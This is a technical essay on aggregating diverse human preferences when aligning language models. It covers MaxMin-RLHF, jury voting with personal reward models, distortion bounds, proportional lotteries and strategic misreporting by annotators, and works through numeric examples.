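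Even a model with no ceiling can't distinguish strong feelings from consistent choices. Suppose one person mildly dislikes detail but chooses very carefully, and another dislikes it ten times as much but chooses with ordinary care. If the first person's extra care multiplies the difference in scores by 10, the probability of picking the less detailed of two responses is σ(10 × 1) for the first person and σ(1 × 10) for the second, which is more than 99.99 per cent for both. A Bradley–Terry model gives them the same large weight, so averaging their rewards would give them equal influence even though the second person feels ten times as strongly.

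The developer could instead rescale each person's scores to run from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. The averages are then 0.70 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.10 for C, so A wins. This removes the advantage of the careful annotator, but it assumes that everyone's best and worst outcomes matter equally, which is false for the dissenters in the table. The developer can't tell from choices alone which assumption is right, so comparing strength of feeling between people requires an outside measure or a moral judgement.

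### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The best-known attempt to apply max–min to language models comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They start with a lower bound on how badly a single reward model must fit a group. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the distance between the pooled weights and the group's own weights is at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the population and D is the maximum length of a response's feature vector. With two groups, ε is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same choice. With more groups, ε measures how much more distinctive this group is than the others.

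One example leaves out the warmth-lovers and compares A with C, using mild dissenters and Bradley–Terry choices. A majority member picks A with probability 0.88 and a dissenter with probability 0.12, so ε is 0.76. The dissenters' share is 0.125 and D is 1, which gives a bound of 0.17. The actual distance is about 1.65, because the pooled weight on detail is 0.65 and the dissenters' is −1, so the bound is loose. It depends more on how distinctive a group is than on how small it is, and reducing a group's share from 10 to 1 per cent raises the bound by only a tenth. A second theorem extends the argument from the reward model to the language model trained on it.

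The proposed remedy has two stages. The first is a group mixture, which the researchers fit by a form of expectation-maximization:

1. Start with a chosen number of reward models.
2. Assign each person wholly to the reward model that makes all their choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

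Suppose one reward model gives detail a weight of 1 and another gives it a weight of −1. If someone picks the less detailed response in three of four pairs, those choices are about seven times as likely under the second model as under the first, so the algorithm assigns that person entirely to the second group. It would do the same if the evidence for the second model were overwhelming or only slight.

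The second stage trains one language model for everybody. At each step, the algorithm calculates every group's expected reward, finds the group with the lowest, and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. As that group's reward rises, another group may become the worst off. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version.

### Tests of MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80 per cent wanted positive reviews, and a minority of 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. One review could satisfy both groups because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment. No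 response can do that when one group wants more detail and another wants less.

In larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes. A single reward model predicted 70 per cent of the second group's choices when the groups were the same size, 49 per cent when the second group was half as large as the first, and 42 per cent when it was a tenth as large. With 60 annotators split evenly between the groups, expectation-maximization assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds.

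The researchers then compared the trained language models with the original, Tulu2-7B, on 50 prompts, again with GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell shows how often the trained model won by the standards of the first and second groups.

| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
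| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the ten-to-one model by 10 to 15 percentage points for the second group. However, its reward models seem to have been trained on data from the evenly split annotators, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The advantage there is 2 to 8 points, and with 50 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points.

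This leaves open how the method performs when the minority is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF served smaller minorities worse. It attributes this to estimation error, because a reward model fitted only to a small group has little data. It proposes learning shared traits from everyone's choices and using each group's own choices only to learn how that group differs, much as the low-rank reward models do.

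### When a small group decides

The minimum does not depend on group size, so a very small group can determine the result. Suppose one more person, with weights (0, −5), joins the population in the table, and the algorithm puts that person in a separate group. The lowest scores are now −10 for A, −5 for B and −1 for C. Max–min now selects C instead of B because the newcomer dislikes warmth, even though 70 of the 101 people like C least.

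Whether this happens depends on how many groups the developer fits. With one group, the method is ordinary RLHF and picks A. With two or three, the newcomer shares a group with other people, and max–min picks B if each group follows its members' average weights. With four, it picks C. Chakraborty and colleagues give the algorithm the number of groups in advance. In their larger experiments they used two, which they knew was correct. On real data, the developer has to choose the number, and clustering methods can find several groups in a population that has none, in which case max–min gives the false groups the same protection as real ones.

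The rule also requires a common zero point, which can't be inferred from people's choices. Subtracting 20 from every score in the dissenters' reward function changes none of their predicted choices but lowers their scores to −30, −20 and −10. They are then the worst-off group whatever the response, so max–min picks C. The published algorithm compares the groups' expected rewards directly. A developer could first set each group's score for the original language model's responses to zero, but that would be another judgement about what counts as badly off.

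*Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max–min as the limiting case of a family of rules with an adjustable exponent. Intermediate settings are less extreme, favouring the worst-off groups while still taking account of the others. A single person would therefore need a much stronger grievance to decide the outcome than under max–min.

### A jury of personal reward models

Another approach is to use voting. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes learning a reward function for each annotator and choosing among a language model's responses by the votes of a selected "jury" of these functions. Each annotator's reward function is a weighted sum of shared functions, as in LoRe, but Freedman drops the simplex constraint in the experiments so that some people can put negative weight on what others value.

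For each decision, the language model writes a varied set of candidate responses. Each juror's reward function ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Only the ranking counts, so multiplying someone's weights by ten doesn't change their ballot. This prevents careful annotators from gaining extra influence, but it also means that dissenters gain none from feeling strongly.

Freedman's preferred rule is instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes to each juror's next choice. It protects against vote splitting among near-copies, which language models often produce. Suppose the candidates include four versions of A and the 70 majority votes split evenly among them. Each version gets 17.5 votes, so B would win a plurality vote with 20. Under instant runoff, the votes for eliminated versions pass to the remaining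 ones, and a version of A wins.

Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Freedman set their weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and authority, by hand to reflect broad assumptions about each period. Juries of 30 chose among responses on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules: plurality, Borda count, instant runoff and Copeland's method, which picks the response that wins the most head-to-head majority contests.

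The four voting rules agreed in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of three questions when the jury was mixed. On gender equality, plurality and instant runoff most often picked the response that sixteenth-century juries favoured, while Borda count and Copeland's method picked the one that twentieth-century juries favoured. The result also depended on which jurors were chosen. On marriage, the most common winner under instant runoff won in only 41 per cent of 200 random mixed juries.

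Random selection can also leave a minority out. A jury of 30 drawn at random from a large population would include no member of a 10 per cent minority about 4 per cent of the time, and no member of a 1 per cent minority about 74 per cent of the time. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes drawing panels of raters that match the population's demographics. Such panels correct for a skewed pool of raters, but they help people with unusual values only to the extent that those values correlate with demographics.

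To keep up with changing values, Freedman would regularly recruit new annotators, estimate their weights on the existing shared functions, and retire the longest-serving jurors. If the population's values move by at most δ between rounds and the jury consists of annotators recruited in the last ω rounds, jurors' outdated values add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the public's. A longer window allows a larger jury but raises this bound. The bound applies only to values that the shared functions can express, so it doesn't cover a new moral concern that they leave out.

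### Votes for types, groups or persons

A blend model has only a few types, so a designer might be tempted to let the types vote. The next table shows the consequences for the original population, whose dissenters are mild. The third column shows the result if training produces two copies of the majority's type, which can happen when shared functions converge.

| Who votes, and how | Winner | With the majority's type duplicated | Are the ten dissenters visible? |
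|---|---|---|---|
| Three types with equal weight, by average reward | B | A and B tie | Their taste is, but not their number |
| Three types weighted by their population shares, by average reward | A | A | Only if the developer publishes the shares |
| Three groups, by max–min | B | B | Yes, if they have their own group |
| 100 persons with one ballot each, by Borda count | A | A | Yes |

Giving each type an equal vote is the worst choice, because a type that training happens to produce twice gets two votes. Weighting types by their shares removes this problem, since the two copies divide one share between them. It also gives the same result as averaging everyone's rewards, because each person's reward is a weighted average of the types' rewards. Duplicating a type doesn't affect the max–min result either, but adding a new extreme type does.

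Offset and continuous models have no types or groups that could vote, so individual people are the natural voters. People can also vote in a blend model if each person's blend is used to rank the responses. In both cases, the developer can publish the ballots, so anyone can see that ten people ranked A last. But a 70 per cent majority still wins under all four of Freedman's voting rules, so publishing the ballots doesn't by itself give the dissenters any influence on the result.

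### Welfare lost by learning only from comparisons

If the goal is high average welfare, a developer who sees only comparisons may lose some of it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method chooses. A distortion of 2 means that people could get only half the average utility that was possible.

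Their model gives everyone utilities between 0 and 1 and a common consistency β, so that a person picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10.

The proof uses an example in which a small group has strong feelings. β is 5, and 2.5 per cent of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The remaining 97.5 per cent value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Votes on every pair of responses then split evenly, because the minority almost always votes for a, which offsets the majority's slight lean against it. The average utility of a is about 0.025, two and a half times that of any other response, but the pooled data do not distinguish a from the others.

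Ordinary RLHF has a worse guarantee. With no limit on how far training can move the language model, the distortion is at least about β when β is large and can't exceed the square of the expression above, or 6.4 for β = 5. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, in which c appears in most comparisons but the original language model almost never produces it. Training must therefore choose between a and b, whose scores come almost entirely from comparisons with c. Because a tiny minority strongly favors b, b beats c slightly more often than a does. RLHF therefore picks b, although a has a far higher average, which shows that pooling can give a tiny group too much influence as well as too little.

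Nash learning looks for a policy, possibly a lottery over responses, that does at least as well as every rival in head-to-head comparisons. It achieves the best possible guarantee, and the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also reports that it matches the lower bound.

A good guarantee on average welfare can still leave a minority badly off. In the population with intense dissenters, A beats B in 57 per cent of comparisons and C in 72 per cent, so Nash learning picks A, the response with the lowest average reward. If we rescale all scores to run from 0 to 1, as the theorem requires, A averages 0.485 and C averages 0.515. The average loss is only about 6 per cent, well within the guarantee, yet each dissenter gets 0 instead of 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao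 whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", so the harsher 2025 results on average welfare may not be final.

With enough comparisons from each person, the developer could avoid the lower bound by estimating everyone's utilities and maximising their true average, which gives a distortion of 1. But this works only if β is the same for everybody. If some people are simply more consistent than others, the developer will mistake their consistency for strong feelings.

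### Sharing the outcome by lottery

If a rule always gives the same response, people who prefer a different one never get their favourite. Random dictatorship instead picks one person at random and gives that person's favourite response. In the example, it would give A 70 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that this rule can't be implemented from anonymous comparisons, because populations with different first choices can produce identical results for every pair of responses.

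They approximate it by calculating an upper limit on each response's first-choice support. If only 30 per cent of people prefer B to A, at most 30 per cent can rank B first. The limit for each response is its lowest vote share against any other response, which is 70 per cent for A, 30 per cent for B and 10 per cent for C. These limits add up to 110 per cent, so the method divides each by that total and gives A 64 per cent of the time, B 27 per cent and C 9 per cent. The dissenters therefore get C about nine-tenths as often as their share of the population would justify.

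This fairness makes the selected responses somewhat less popular. Kim and colleagues compared methods on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice beat a randomly selected film 78 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the proportional method. But RLHF gave no chance of selection to at least one film that some people ranked first, while the proportional method gave every film at least 49 per cent of its proportional chance. The researchers prove that no rule can guarantee every group a share and also always pick a response that beats all others by majority vote, so their method includes a setting for adjusting gradually between the two goals.

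Proportional lotteries also count only first choices, so B gets no extra weight for being acceptable to everyone. And they make a chatbot's behaviour vary at random. That may be harmless for the length of an answer, but a policy on dangerous requests that applied 91 per cent of the time would satisfy few people on either side.

### Incentives to exaggerate

Some people may answer strategically once they know how their answers will affect the outcome. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences under both average reward and MaxMin-RLHF.

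In their max–min example, one annotator has weights (1, 0) and another has (½, ½). Response a is at (½, ½) and response b is at (¾, 0). With honest reports, a gives both annotators a reward of ½, while b gives them ¾ and ⅜, so max–min picks a. If the first annotator claims weights of (1, −1), a appears to give that person 0. Max–min then picks b, and the first annotator's true reward rises from ½ to ¾.

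The dissenters could do the same. If all ten reported (−10, −5) instead of (−10, 0), pretending to dislike warmth, B's lowest score would fall to −5 and max–min would pick C, their favourite. People who make comparisons don't report weights directly, but they can exaggerate by choosing the same way every time. This kind of exaggeration doesn't help under a rule that uses only rankings, though people can still gain by misstating the order. On the film data, Kim and colleagues found that a group could raise its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. With one setting of their own method, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

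Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof relies on the classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Telling the truth is always best under random dictatorship, which is one such rule, because a person's ballot matters only if the system draws it. But random dictatorship doesn't favor a compromise that most people rank second.

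The researchers therefore settle for a rule that is approximately safe. They estimate each person's weights and take the median on each feature separately. People then gain little by misreporting, provided that the language model can adjust each feature independently and each person has supplied enough informative comparisons. In the population of 100, the median weights are (1, 0), which favour more detail. Earlier, ten people reversed a decision based on the mean by reporting −8 instead of −1. The median on detail stays at 1 whatever they report, even if their true weight is −8.
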